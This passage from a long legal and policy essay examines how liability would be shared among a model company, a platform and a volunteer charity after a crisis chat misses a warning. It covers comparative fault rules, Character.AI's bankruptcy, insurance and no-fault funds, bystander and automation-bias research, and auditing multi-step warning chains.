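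Timing could therefore decide who pays. If the woman was hurt five minutes after Joan took over, an alarm from Joan would have come too late, so her silence was not a cause under the but-for test. An alarm from Daniel half an hour earlier might have worked, but the woman usually has to show that it would more likely than not have prevented the injury. If she can show only a 40 per cent chance, most courts would award her nothing. Courts in some American states award partial damages for a lost chance of recovery, mainly in medical cases.

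### When the injured person's own act intervenes

The invented case leaves open how the woman was injured. If she hurt herself, the defendants will argue that her own act broke the chain of causation. American courts traditionally accepted this argument, treating suicide as a deliberate act that ended the liability of anyone who had merely been careless. They made exceptions where the defendant had caused a mental illness so severe that the person could not control the impulse, and where the defendant had charge of the person, as a hospital or jail does.

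The test in the *Restatement (Third)* is whether the harm was one of the risks that made the conduct careless. This test favours the woman. Ignoring a warning on a crisis chat is careless largely because the person may harm themselves, so it would be odd to excuse the charity when they do.

English law reached a similar position in *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999). The police knew that a prisoner was a suicide risk but failed to take a precaution, and after he killed himself they argued that he had acted deliberately. The House of Lords held that his act did not break the chain of causation, because it was the very thing the police had to guard against, but halved the damages to reflect his own responsibility. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), a patient had harmed herself in hospital. The Supreme Court of New Jersey refused to reduce her damages because the hospital's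 duty included preventing such harm.

A volunteer chat has much less control over people than a jail or a hospital ward does. It can't remove dangerous objects or sit with the person, and a court could reasonably limit its duty to what it offered, which was company and a moderator who could call for help. The defendants might also point out that the woman was already unwell, as OpenAI did about Adam Raine in *Raine*. That is not a complete defence if their failings caused the injury, but it may reduce the damages if she would probably have suffered some of the harm anyway.

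### Setting the shares

A court that finds several parties liable may then have to assign each a percentage of the responsibility. There is no formula for this, so two juries could hear the same evidence about the night chat and set shares that differ by 20 percentage points. The *Restatement (Third)* tells juries to consider how risky each party's conduct was, what the party knew about the risk, and how strongly the conduct was connected with the harm. English judges divide the damages as they find "just and equitable", given each party's responsibility.

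The comparison is harder still if one party was careless and another sold a defective product without being careless, but courts make it anyway. In *Safeway Stores v. Nest-Kart* (1978), a shopping trolley broke and injured a customer. The jury assigned 80 per cent of the responsibility to the supermarket, which had been negligent, and 20 per cent to the trolley's maker, which was liable only because the product was defective. The Supreme Court of California let the two companies divide the damages in those proportions.

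An older American method avoids comparison by dividing the damages equally. Open Casebook's *Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act (1955)* explains that under this model law, which many states have adopted at least in part, each of three liable defendants has a "pro rata share" of one third. Equal division is simple, but the platform in the night chat would owe as much as the charity even if the platform's part had been small.

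In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed another way to set shares, in a draft regulation on AI liability that never became law. All operators of an AI system would have been jointly and severally liable, and they would have divided the cost according to how much control each had over the risk. This would suit a support network fairly well, because control is easier to establish than blame: a contract or a settings page often shows who could change what. It would probably increase the platform's share, since the platform built the moderator's screen and decided what text to send to the model.

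Contracts can change how the parties divide liability. The charity may have clicked through terms that require it to reimburse the platform for any claim, or that cap what the platform owes it at a year's fees. Such terms don't ordinarily reduce what the woman can claim, since she never agreed to them. But because of them, the party with the least bargaining power may pay more than its share of the fault.

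### Dividing $1,000,000

Suppose a court values the woman's injury at $1,000,000. It finds the model company 40 per cent responsible, the charity 40 per cent and the platform 20 per cent. The charity's share includes what its volunteers did, and the court assigns no responsibility to the woman. The charity can pay only $50,000 of its $400,000 share, which leaves a shortfall of $350,000.

Under several liability, each party pays only its own share. The model company pays $400,000, the platform $200,000 and the charity its $50,000. The woman receives $650,000 and bears the whole shortfall.

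Joint and several liability lets her collect the full $1,000,000 from any one of them. If she collects it from the model company, the company can seek contribution, meaning reimbursement from the others for their shares. It recovers $200,000 from the platform and $50,000 from the charity, and bears the remaining $750,000. If she collects from the platform instead, the platform recovers $400,000 from the model company and $50,000 from the charity, and bears $550,000 even though it had only a fifth of the fault.

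Reallocation divides the shortfall among the parties that can pay, in proportion to their shares. The model company's share is twice the platform's, so the company pays two thirds of the $350,000 shortfall, or about $233,333, and the platform pays about $116,667.

| Rule | Woman receives | Model company bears | Platform bears | Charity bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $650,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 |
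| Joint and several, collected from the model company | $1,000,000 | $750,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Joint and several, collected from the platform | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | $550,000 | $50,000 |
| Reallocation | $1,000,000 | $633,333 | $316,667 | $50,000 |

A court could also combine the rules. The woman could collect everything from one party, and the court could then reallocate the shortfall when that party seeks contribution. She would need to pursue only one defendant, and her choice would not affect what each party finally pays.

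A settlement can change what the other contributors owe. Suppose the woman settles with the charity for the $50,000 it has. Under the 1955 model law, the court subtracts that sum from her damages, and the other two still owe her $950,000. Under a later model law, the Uniform Comparative Fault Act of 1977, the court subtracts the charity's 40 per cent share, so they owe her only $600,000. Settling could therefore cost her $350,000 under the later law.

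### Where each rule applies

England, Ireland, Germany and France generally let an injured person claim the full sum from any party liable for the same harm. American states once did much the same, but most have restricted the rule since the 1980s.

According to *12.3.4 Special Problems Under UCATA*, Arizona changed to several liability through a 1987 amendment that abolished joint and several liability and made each wrongdoer responsible only for its own degree of fault. ALEC's *Fair Share Act*, a model bill from a group that drafts legislation for conservative state lawmakers, takes the same approach. The bill keeps joint liability for people who deliberately plan a wrong together and for those who are vicariously liable, so the charity would still answer for Daniel.

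The model bill also lets defendants ask the jury to assign part of the fault to somebody who isn't in court. This could matter a lot in a support network, where many of the people who might be blamed are absent. The platform could name a volunteer who is immune, a former moderator nobody can find, or even the sister. A court might decide that the sister owed no duty, but each percentage point of fault the jury assigned to an absent person could cost the woman $10,000.

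Other states keep joint and several liability only for defendants above a certain share of fault. A 1987 Texas law generally exempted defendants less than 20 per cent at fault, according to ATRA's *Joint and Several Liability*, a list of state laws kept by a lobby group that seeks to limit lawsuits. Texas now generally requires a share of more than 50 per cent. None of the parties in the night chat reaches that figure, so the woman would receive $650,000, as in Arizona. Such thresholds protect defendants most when many parties contributed to the harm, which is also when the injured person has the most trouble working out whom to sue.

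Since 1986, defendants in California have been jointly and severally liable for economic losses such as treatment costs and lost wages, but generally only severally liable for pain and distress. If $600,000 of the woman's damages were economic, she would receive between $840,000 and $890,000, depending on who got the charity's $50,000.

Reallocation is less common. Connecticut uses a version of it in negligence cases, but the claimant must first try in good faith to collect the money and then apply to the court within a year of the final judgment. *HB 1358*, a Washington State bill from the early 1990s, would have divided an uncollectible sum among all the defendants according to their fault.

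The Uniform Comparative Fault Act makes a claimant who was also at fault bear part of the shortfall. If a jury found the woman 10 per cent at fault and reduced the other shares in proportion, she would lose $100,000 for her own fault and about $48,000 more as her part of the charity's shortfall, and receive roughly $852,000. Brewer (1985), in *Where Is the Principle of Fairness in Joint*, criticises Missouri's highest court for apparently rejecting this provision and keeping full joint and several liability when it adopted comparative fault in the 1980s. Missouri has since introduced a threshold of 51 per cent.

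The EU's new rules favour the injured person. Article 12 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires businesses liable for the same damage under the directive to be jointly and severally liable. Under Article 13, a manufacturer cannot pay less because someone outside the product's supply chain also contributed to the damage, but the injured person's own fault can reduce or remove its liability. If the summariser was defective, the model company could not deduct 40 per cent because the charity was careless. National law mostly governs how the businesses divide the cost.

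Article 12 makes an exception for a platform that builds a small company's software into its product and agrees by contract not to seek reimbursement from that company. The platform then cannot recover from the company if the software turns out to be defective. The large model companies would not qualify, but a start-up that had adapted a model to summarise crisis chats might. If the platform had made such an agreement and the woman collected all her damages from it, it could recover only the charity's $50,000 and would bear the remaining $950,000.

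### Character.AI's bankruptcy

The charity can't pay in the worked example, but AI companies can run out of money too. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts or its sale. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing that attributed the bankruptcy to high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so lawsuits were only part of the problem.

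They did make the company hard to sell. *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026) describes a court declaration by the company's banker, which said that an earlier bank had approached about 28 possible buyers and received one proposal, which the company could not use. The others had consistently said that the "litigation and regulatory overhang" was too great.

Character.AI settled five cases with Megan Garcia and other families, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether the company still owes any of those families money. Pennsylvania and Kentucky, which have made legal claims against it, are among its 20 largest unsecured creditors, meaning creditors with no right to particular assets. People with unpaid injury claims are usually unsecured creditors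 too, so they share whatever remains after the company pays lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy. The bankruptcy filing also automatically pauses most private lawsuits against the company.

They generally can't pursue the new owner instead. The court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) proposes to sell the assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". In such a sale, old claims normally attach to the money the buyer pays and don't follow the business. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the first offer for the app included taking on "certain liabilities". However, that phrase often means supplier contracts and running costs.

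After an auction on 1 December, the company chose two winning bids. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition offered more than $32 million for the app, the brand and the models, and Disney offered $20 million, mostly for a licence to some of the technology. The company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), calls this "a successful outcome for all of our stakeholders" but doesn't mention people with injury claims. A judge is due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December. Forty-two attorneys general have objected, mainly over the privacy of users' chats.

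The money may not cover the debts. Only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), and Rijo reports that Disney had paid $7.5 million of its price before the filing. The company had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. It may have other assets, and insurance might pay some claims directly, but an injured person may well not be paid in full.

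The choice of rule matters most when one defendant can't pay its full share. Garcia also sued Google, which paid $2.7 billion in 2024 in a deal that brought Character.AI's founders back to Google (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Suppose a jury in a later case awarded $10 million and found Character.AI 80 per cent responsible and Google 20 per cent, and the bankruptcy paid ten cents on the dollar. Under several liability, the family would receive $2 million from Google and $800,000 from the bankruptcy. Under joint and several liability, it could collect the full $10 million from Google. No jury has found Google responsible in these cases, and several liability has been the general rule since 2006 in Florida, where Garcia's son lived.

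### Paying for other people's fault

An earlier Florida case is a notorious example of joint and several liability. In 1971 a man rammed his fiancée's car on a miniature racetrack at Walt Disney World and injured her. A jury found her 14 per cent at fault, him 85 per cent and Disney 1 per cent. Disney had to pay 86 per cent of the damages, and the Florida Supreme Court upheld the result in *Walt Disney World Co. v. Wood* (1987).

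Most people find this unfair, and a model company might see itself in Disney's position. It sells summaries for a fraction of a cent each and can't supervise its customers, yet one careless charity could cost it a million dollars. Claimants would have reason to name the company in every suit because it has money. The company might settle weak claims to avoid the risk, or refuse to supply small peer-run groups, the customers least likely to have insurance.

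One answer is that a party with 1 per cent of the fault can be responsible for more than 1 per cent of the harm. If Disney's failing was a but-for cause, the woman would not have been hurt without it. This has some force, but it doesn't explain why Disney should bear the fiancé's share as well as its own. A more persuasive answer compares Disney with the person who would otherwise lose the money. The woman in the night chat is not at fault, yet under several liability she loses $350,000 because a charity she didn't choose has no money. The platform chose the charity and could have required proof of insurance before signing the contract.

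The model company may have had no such choice, since it dealt only with the platform. Reallocation reduces the unfairness to both. A court could also exempt a party with a very small share, say under 10 per cent, as long as the others could pay. Whichever rule applies, the charity's volunteers need separate protection. They have no general immunity in England, so joint and several liability would in theory let the woman recover all her damages from Daniel.

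### Compulsory insurance

All the rules give the woman the same $1,000,000 if every party can pay, so legislators could require each service organisation, platform and model company to carry insurance, as drivers must. In the worked example, a charity with enough cover would pay its $400,000 share, and nobody else would have to make up a shortfall. If one service in 2,000 faced a claim of that size each year, cover would cost an average of $200 per service a year, plus the insurer's expenses and profit.

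That rate is invented, and a real insurer would have little experience to base one on. Some policies exclude harm from generative AI, so a law requiring charities to insure against it might force those that couldn't find cover to close. The European Parliament's 2020 proposal would have required insurance only for high-risk systems, so it probably wouldn't have applied to most peer-support tools. Insurers might also require the kind of script that Mead disliked as a condition of cover.

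Insurance doesn't remove the need to prove fault, either. The woman would still have to show which party failed and that the failure caused her injury, though she could then be sure of payment. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund, compensates people hurt by uninsured or untraced drivers. A similar body could pay the share owed by a charity that had broken the law by not insuring.

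### A no-fault fund

A no-fault fund would pay injured people regardless of who was to blame. The United States has had one for vaccines since 1988. It compensates people for certain injuries, with a limit of $250,000 for pain and suffering. The money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents. New Zealand's much broader public accident scheme covers most physical injuries, whoever caused them, and in return people generally can't sue for compensation.

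A levy on peer support alone would raise little money for such a fund. The 300 charities imagined earlier, with 100 chats a night each, would handle about 11 million chats a year. One cent a chat would raise roughly $110,000, and covering one $1,000,000 award a year would take about nine cents a chat. A charge on all commercial use of language models would be far smaller for each user, but most of the businesses paying it would have nothing to do with people in distress.

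It is also hard to decide what the fund should pay for. The vaccine programme uses a table of particular injuries and how soon after a dose they must appear, and an injury that fits the table generally qualifies without further proof. Nobody could draw up a similar table for conversations. Many people who use a crisis chat are already at risk, and some will come to harm however well the service treats them. If the fund paid all of them, it would be a form of disability insurance. If it paid only those whom the service had harmed, its staff would have to decide the same questions of causation as a court.

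New Zealand's scheme shows how a fund might still exclude the people in question. It generally denies most compensation for deliberately self-inflicted injuries, unless they result from a mental injury the scheme already covers. If the woman in the night chat had hurt herself, she might get little compensation.

A fund for support services could drop that exclusion and pay a fixed sum quickly, leaving larger claims to the courts. It could also charge companies more when their tools drew more claims, which would give them a reason to improve. But it might pay the woman without anybody finding out why the summary omitted the goodbye or why the screen stayed blank, unless the law also let the fund demand the records.

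## Whether adding an AI system weakens each helper's sense of responsibility

Who should answer for harm depends partly on whether volunteers become less watchful when an AI model is also reading the messages. If they do, a charity that switches one on creates a new danger, and it seems unfair to judge Daniel as if he had been working alone. If a model instead helps people notice and correct lapses, a charity might be careless not to use one. Psychologists have studied a similar question about human helpers since the 1960s, and their answer has become more hopeful.

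### The seizure on the intercom

The classic experiment resembles an online support group. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, invited students at New York University to discuss the personal problems of college life over an intercom. Each student sat alone in a small room, supposedly to keep everyone anonymous, and the experimenter promised not to listen. The other voices were recordings. In one, a man mentioned with some embarrassment that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he began to stammer, begged for help, said he was going to die and fell silent. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student couldn't ask what anybody else was doing.

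The experiment varied how many other people the student thought were listening. The last column of the table applies a formula from the paper. If *n* people decide independently and each helps with probability *P*, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ.

| People who seemed to hear the seizure | Students who reported it before it ended | Average time to report | Chance that at least one person would report it |
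|---|---|---|---|
| The student alone | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| The student and one other | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| The student and four others | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

Everyone who thought they were the only listener eventually went for help. Of those who thought four others were listening, 38 per cent never did. Many of these students had trembling hands and asked whether the man was all right, so they weren't indifferent. Darley and Latané thought they were still struggling to decide when the experiment ended. They suggested that each person in a group feels less responsible, expects less of the blame, and can suppose that somebody else has already acted, as Joan supposed Daniel had.

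The last column is more encouraging, because five hesitant listeners were about as likely as a lone listener to produce at least one report. But the group's report would have come later. Darley and Latané calculated that by 45 seconds into the seizure, a lone listener would have helped about half the time and a group of five would not have helped at all.

### What later research changed

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly modest effect. The effect was weaker when the situation was dangerous and when the bystanders knew one another. The researchers think people recognise a dangerous emergency sooner and more clearly.

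The Psychologist describes an earlier experiment by Fischer in which a man began to threaten a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50 per cent of people who were alone went to help her, but only 6 per cent of those with a companion did. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44 and 40 per cent.

In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander tried to calm things down or help the victim in 90.9 per cent of them. On average, 16 bystanders were present and nearly four intervened. Each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would help by about 10 per cent. Philpot and colleagues also note that later work has questioned the story behind bystander research, in which 38 neighbours supposedly watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York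 in 1964 and did nothing.

A crisis chat is more like the intercom than the street. Everyone near a fight can see it and whether anyone has stepped in, but a goodbye in the eighth of eleven messages is easy to miss or misread, and Joan could not see what Daniel had done. In the charity's favour, its volunteers may know one another, and the rota makes it someone's job to answer.

Nobody on a forum is scheduled to answer posts. A post may go unanswered because of the bystander effect, but its readers may also have had nothing useful to add, or may never have seen it. Better evidence of the effect comes from a study published in 2000, in which the psychologist Patrick Markey asked for simple help in online chat groups. Help took longer to arrive when more people were present, but this delay almost disappeared when he addressed someone by name. People also reply more often, and more helpfully,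 to an email sent to them alone than to one with several recipients. Naming a person is an easy remedy, and Daniel's hand-off could have included a request for Joan, by name, to check whether anyone had raised an alarm.

### When the other helper is a machine

In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense*, Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026) tested whether a program can have the same effect as another person. Participants pressed a key to stop a circle growing on their screen. The longer they waited, the fewer points they lost, but they lost the most if the circle turned red. They played some rounds alone and others with "Bobby", an artificial partner that had a smiling face and could also stop the circle.

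In the first experiment, 123 people acted in 82 per cent of rounds when alone and 68 per cent with Bobby. In the second, 102 people acted in 83 per cent of rounds when alone and 66 per cent with Bobby. Participants also felt less in control with Bobby. In the second experiment, their average rating of control fell from about 72 out of 100 to 62. When Bobby could only watch, they acted and felt much as they did alone.

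People might have acted less often with Bobby mostly because its program let it act in up to 30 per cent of rounds, and once it had stopped the circle the person no longer could. The loss of control is harder to explain this way. A third measure, people's estimates of the delay between an action and its result, suggested a stronger sense of agency with Bobby, but researchers disagree about what these estimates measure.

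The experiments had no human partner for comparison, as Dolan (2026) notes in *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*. In an earlier thesis, *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, people felt less in control whether they believed they were working with a human, a robotic avatar or a computer. This may be because someone or something else could act. If so, a tool that only summarises messages should affect volunteers less than an alert system that can summon the moderator. The night chat had both, and the alert system gave everyone another reason to assume there was no danger when no warning came.

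Machines may also affect whether people offer help. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which people who read about robots disinfecting hospitals during the Covid pandemic were less willing to donate or volunteer than those who read about humans doing it. Nanyang Technological University's *Could AI Be Making Us Less Kind?* (2026) reports a similar result for customers in AI-run services, and attributes it to a weaker sense of connection with other people. These studies concern generosity in general, so they are more relevant to recruiting volunteers than to how carefully a volunteer reads.

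But AI can also lead people to help more. In *Leveraging AI for Direct Bystander Intervention Against Cyberbullying* (2026), participants intervened more often against online bullying when they had EmojiGen, an AI tool that gave them a way to respond, even though their sense of personal responsibility did not increase significantly. The study uses a standard model in which a bystander has to notice an event, recognise it as an emergency, accept responsibility, know how to help, and then act. After the intercom experiment, 18 of 65 students reported thinking "I didn't know what to do", and 26 reported not knowing exactly what was happening. A drafting tool could help a volunteer with the first problem. A summary that leaves out the goodbye makes the second problem worse, and a drafting tool can't fix that because the volunteer doesn't know there is anything to respond to.

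### Whom people hold responsible

In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, 300 people read about a legal decision in which AI played a small, moderate or large part. As the AI's part grew, the average rating of the human's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale, and the AI's rose from 1.99 to 4.76. The shift is sensible because the scenarios also gave the human less authority as the AI did more.

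Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people can assign a human more responsibility when the human works with an AI. In four studies, about 1,800 participants considered a two-member bank team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, with nothing to show which member was at fault. On a scale of 0 to 100, they gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the other member was an AI than when it was a person. They did this even when they imagined being the human themselves. The researchers' explanation is that people expect the human to take charge because they think an AI has less freedom to decide.

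These results are compatible if people excuse a human who had little say but expect more of one who could have overruled the machine. Daniel could have rewritten the whole draft, so people might blame him more than if another volunteer had written it, which would put him in Elish's moral crumple zone. But both results come from imagined cases in which participants had nothing to lose, and someone facing an angry family might be quicker to blame the software.

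How a company presents its tool may also affect how responsible helpers feel. *It’s the AI’s fault, not mine* found that people blame an AI more when they perceive it as having a mind. To create that impression, the researchers called the AI Tony and described it as a "fun-loving guy" who plays the guitar. A charity that wants its volunteers to feel responsible for what they send should probably not present its drafting tool as if it were a person.

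Using a machine can also make it easier for people to do what they know is wrong. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* describes research with thousands of participants, who were more likely to cheat when they delegated a task to AI, especially if they could encourage it to break the rules without telling it to. A volunteer who would never type a false "I've been through this too" might send one that an AI drafted.

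### Accepting what the machine suggests

A volunteer can feel fully responsible for a reply and still trust the tool too much, a tendency researchers call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Daniel would have made an error of commission if he had sent a harmful draft. Missing the line about the sister was an error of omission, which is harder to guard against because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

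The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

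According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, 223 health professionals in a simulated study made far better decisions with correct AI support, but did worse with incorrect support than with none. A tool that is nearly always right could therefore improve decisions on average while making its rare mistakes more dangerous.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they viewed AI more favourably. In the night chat, sending the draft took one click, but checking the summary meant scrolling back through the messages while other people waited.

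*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in ordinary medical practice, offers some reassurance. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't, so the doctors evidently weren't just copying what the chatbot wrote. But they could question and examine the patient themselves, and the similarity of their notes doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious mistake.

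*Trusting the Tool* also mentions the simple remedy of asking people to decide before they see the machine's decision. A charity could hide the summary until the volunteer has read the messages and marked the chat as worrying or not. The charity would then have to accept that the tool no longer saved much time.

### Twelve peer supporters and six experts

In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?*, Sim, Lee and Choo (2025) tested AI-suggested replies with twelve trained peer supporters in Singapore. Each supporter chatted for about half an hour with a language model playing a distressed client. After each client message, the screen offered three possible replies: an open question, an expression of empathy, and some reassurance or guidance. Graphs showed the client's supposed emotions. Six mental health professionals then each reviewed recordings of two of the chats.

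Nine of the supporters used the suggestions. They edited a suggestion 21 times, combined several nine times, and sent one unchanged only six times. One supporter said that some suggestions were better than what they would have typed, while others found them too generic or too late. One proposed letting the tool take over the conversation while the supporter took a break. That is understandable in tiring work, but it would leave no person monitoring the conversation.

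The experts praised much of what they saw, including the supporters' warmth and their use of the client's own words. But they also found that supporters missed signs of distress and gave advice too early. In one chat the client spoke of wanting to "escape from all these", and the experts worried that supporters were moving towards solutions without exploring what such remarks meant. In another, the supporter tried to distract the client by talking about leaves turning yellow.

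These lapses cannot be blamed on the AI, because every supporter used it and the study cannot show whether they would have missed more or fewer signs without it. The expert who criticised the talk of leaves thought that this supporter had ignored more suitable suggestions. The experts tended to find sessions with more use of the suggestions more natural but less in line with the principles of psychological first aid, although twelve sessions are too few to support firm conclusions about either pattern.

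Sim and colleagues also caution against treating the experts' opinions as the correct answer. Practical advice or a personal story may seem premature to a clinician and still be good peer support. This argument is weaker when someone hints at danger. The client was also unusually polite and easy to calm, so a real person in distress would probably have been harder to read.

The study suggests that a competent tool is not enough to prevent lapses. The supporters had training, only one client, and a steady supply of reasonable suggestions, but experts still thought they had missed things.

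### Why a second checker may add nothing

Charities often justify these tools as a second pair of eyes. Suppose that 100 chats contain a warning, and that the model and the volunteer would each miss 20 per cent of warnings. If they check independently, the model misses 20 and the volunteer catches 16 of those, so together they miss only 4:

0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, or 4 per cent.

Now suppose the volunteer always defers to the model and worries only when the summary mentions something worrying. The volunteer then catches none of the 20 warnings the model missed, so the pair miss 20 per cent, the same as the model would alone.

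Most volunteers would defer to the model sometimes but not always. One who deferred half the time would check about 10 of the 20 chats where the model missed a warning and catch 8, leaving 12 per cent of warnings missed. If the model missed 30 per cent, a volunteer who always deferred to it would also miss 30 per cent, which is worse than the 20 per cent they would miss without it.

Two checkers can also miss the same warnings when neither defers to the other, because some warnings are harder to spot. Suppose 10 of the 100 warnings are so faint that both checkers always miss them, and each checker independently misses one in nine of the other 90. Each still misses 20 in total, but both miss the 10 faint ones and about one more, so about 11 per cent of warnings go unnoticed rather than 4 per cent.

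Independent checking also has a drawback. If two checkers each raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of safe chats, and either can alert the moderator, the moderator will get a false alarm in almost 10 per cent of safe chats. A moderator with forty chats may start to ignore alarms, much as the Therac-25 operator ignored error messages. The charity might do better to have someone briefly check each alarm before it reaches the moderator.

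The formula for the intercom experiment assumes the same independence. Five students in separate rooms could make up for one another's hesitation because each had heard the man directly. But if five volunteers have all read the same faulty summary, they can't make up for its errors unless one of them goes back to the original messages, as Joan did.

### How a model differs from another bystander

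Some of the students in the intercom study worried about overreacting and looking foolish, and a volunteer might hesitate to wake a supervisor for the same reason. A model has no fear of blame or embarrassment, so it can raise an alarm at four in the morning without that worry. But it also won't worry afterwards about whether it should have spoken up, so the charity can't rely on conscience to make it more careful the next time.

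Asking an AI for help is also easier. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) suggests that handing work to an AI has fewer social drawbacks than handing it to a colleague. Daniel might not want to ask Joan to read every chat again, but he could ask a model without annoying anyone. That convenience could tempt him to hand over reading he ought to do himself.

Human lapses vary. One volunteer may be tired, and another may misunderstand a phrase that a third would recognise. A model tends to repeat the same omission, so adding more volunteers who read its summaries will not help. However, a consistent fault is easier to find than varied human ones.

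In the intercom experiment, the students who helped most reliably were those who believed that nobody else could. Volunteers who always work with an AI system may never feel this way, even when they are the only human reading. A charity could restore some of that feeling by telling volunteers which tasks the software does not perform. For example, it could tell them that nobody else is checking a chat for danger, if that is true.

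Finally, a model can leave a complete record of what it received, what it wrote and what the volunteer changed. People rarely remember a night shift in such detail. With that record, a supervisor could see that Daniel never opened the original messages, or that twenty volunteers had all missed the same kind of line. This is the strongest reason to think a model could make lapses easier to correct, but it only holds if somebody keeps the record and reads it.

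### From the laboratory to a real support network

Current evidence suggests that over-reliance on the tool is a bigger danger than volunteers ceasing to feel responsible. Experiments have repeatedly found over-reliance, including among trained professionals, while the findings on responsibility vary with how much authority the human has. A charity that reminds volunteers they are responsible won't help much if they already believe it but never see the warning.

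The size of the problem in a real network is much less certain. The radiologists received wrong suggestions in 30 per cent of the later cases, far more often than a charity would tolerate. A volunteer can also check a short chat by reading it, while looking longer at a difficult mammogram may not help a radiologist. But an hour-long experiment can't show how carefully a volunteer reads after six months of good summaries.

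Interface design may also change the results. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), pairs of people held discussions with an AI under three screen layouts. The people with stronger preferences about the outcome than their partners reported slacking less in the "Roundtable" layout than in the other two. Their partners reported no significant difference. Most of the other experiments involved one person and one machine, while a support network has several of each. Le told Dolan that groups of three or more would be an interesting next step.

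A trial in a working service could answer much of this question. The charity could randomly assign chats so that some volunteers see the summary immediately and others only after reading the messages, then count the warnings that reach the moderator. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in missed warnings from 20 to 10 per cent, it would need about 200 chats containing a warning in each group. If one chat in 100 contains a warning, a charity that handles 100 chats a night would need more than a year. A platform that serves 300 such charities could collect enough chats in two nights, but people would still have to read a large sample of them to find the warnings that everyone had missed.

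## Who should keep the records and audit the whole network

A support network can lose a third of its warnings even when everyone in it seems to be doing well. Suppose a charity uses a model that flags 90 per cent of the chats containing a danger sign. Volunteers act on 90 per cent of the flagged chats by passing a warning to a friend or relative the user has named. These contacts respond to 80 per cent of the warnings they are sent. If volunteers never spot a sign that the model missed, the chance that a danger sign leads to a response is:

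0.90 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.648, or about 65 per cent.

Of every 1,000 danger signs, the model misses 100. The volunteers fail to act on 90 of the 900 it flags, and the contacts don't respond to 162 of the remaining 810. The contacts respond to the other 648, so in 352 of the 1,000 cases the person hears from nobody.

If the parties audit themselves separately, they will report 90, 90 and 80 per cent, and each figure may look acceptable. The volunteers' figure leaves out the 100 chats that the model never flagged. Each of three equally reliable steps would have to work about 96.5 per cent of the time for 90 per cent of warnings to get through. The full calculation also shows where an improvement would help most. Raising the contacts' response rate from 80 to 90 per cent would get 729 warnings through, slightly more than the 713 from raising the model's rate from 90 to 99 per cent. It might also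 be cheaper, if it only means asking each contact for a second phone number.

Multiplying the rates is valid only if the auditor measures each one on the cases that the previous step passed on. Volunteers who act on 90 per cent of obvious training examples may act on a much smaller share of the ambiguous chats that a real model flags.

Some failures don't appear in anyone's own figures. If a warning goes to a number that the contact gave up last year, the charity records it as sent and the contact has nothing to record. In the night chat, an audit of Daniel might show that he followed the handbook, and an audit of Joan might show that she read the messages carefully. Neither audit would necessarily show whether one of them had told the moderator.

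### How far each party can see

Companies that build software from one another's services generally know whom they deal with directly, and perhaps whom those parties deal with, but little beyond that. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) call this limit the "accountability horizon" in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*. The company that trained a model doesn't know all the settings in which people will use it, while its customers know the setting but can't inspect the model. Assessing the risks properly requires both kinds of knowledge, so in many cases no single party can do it.

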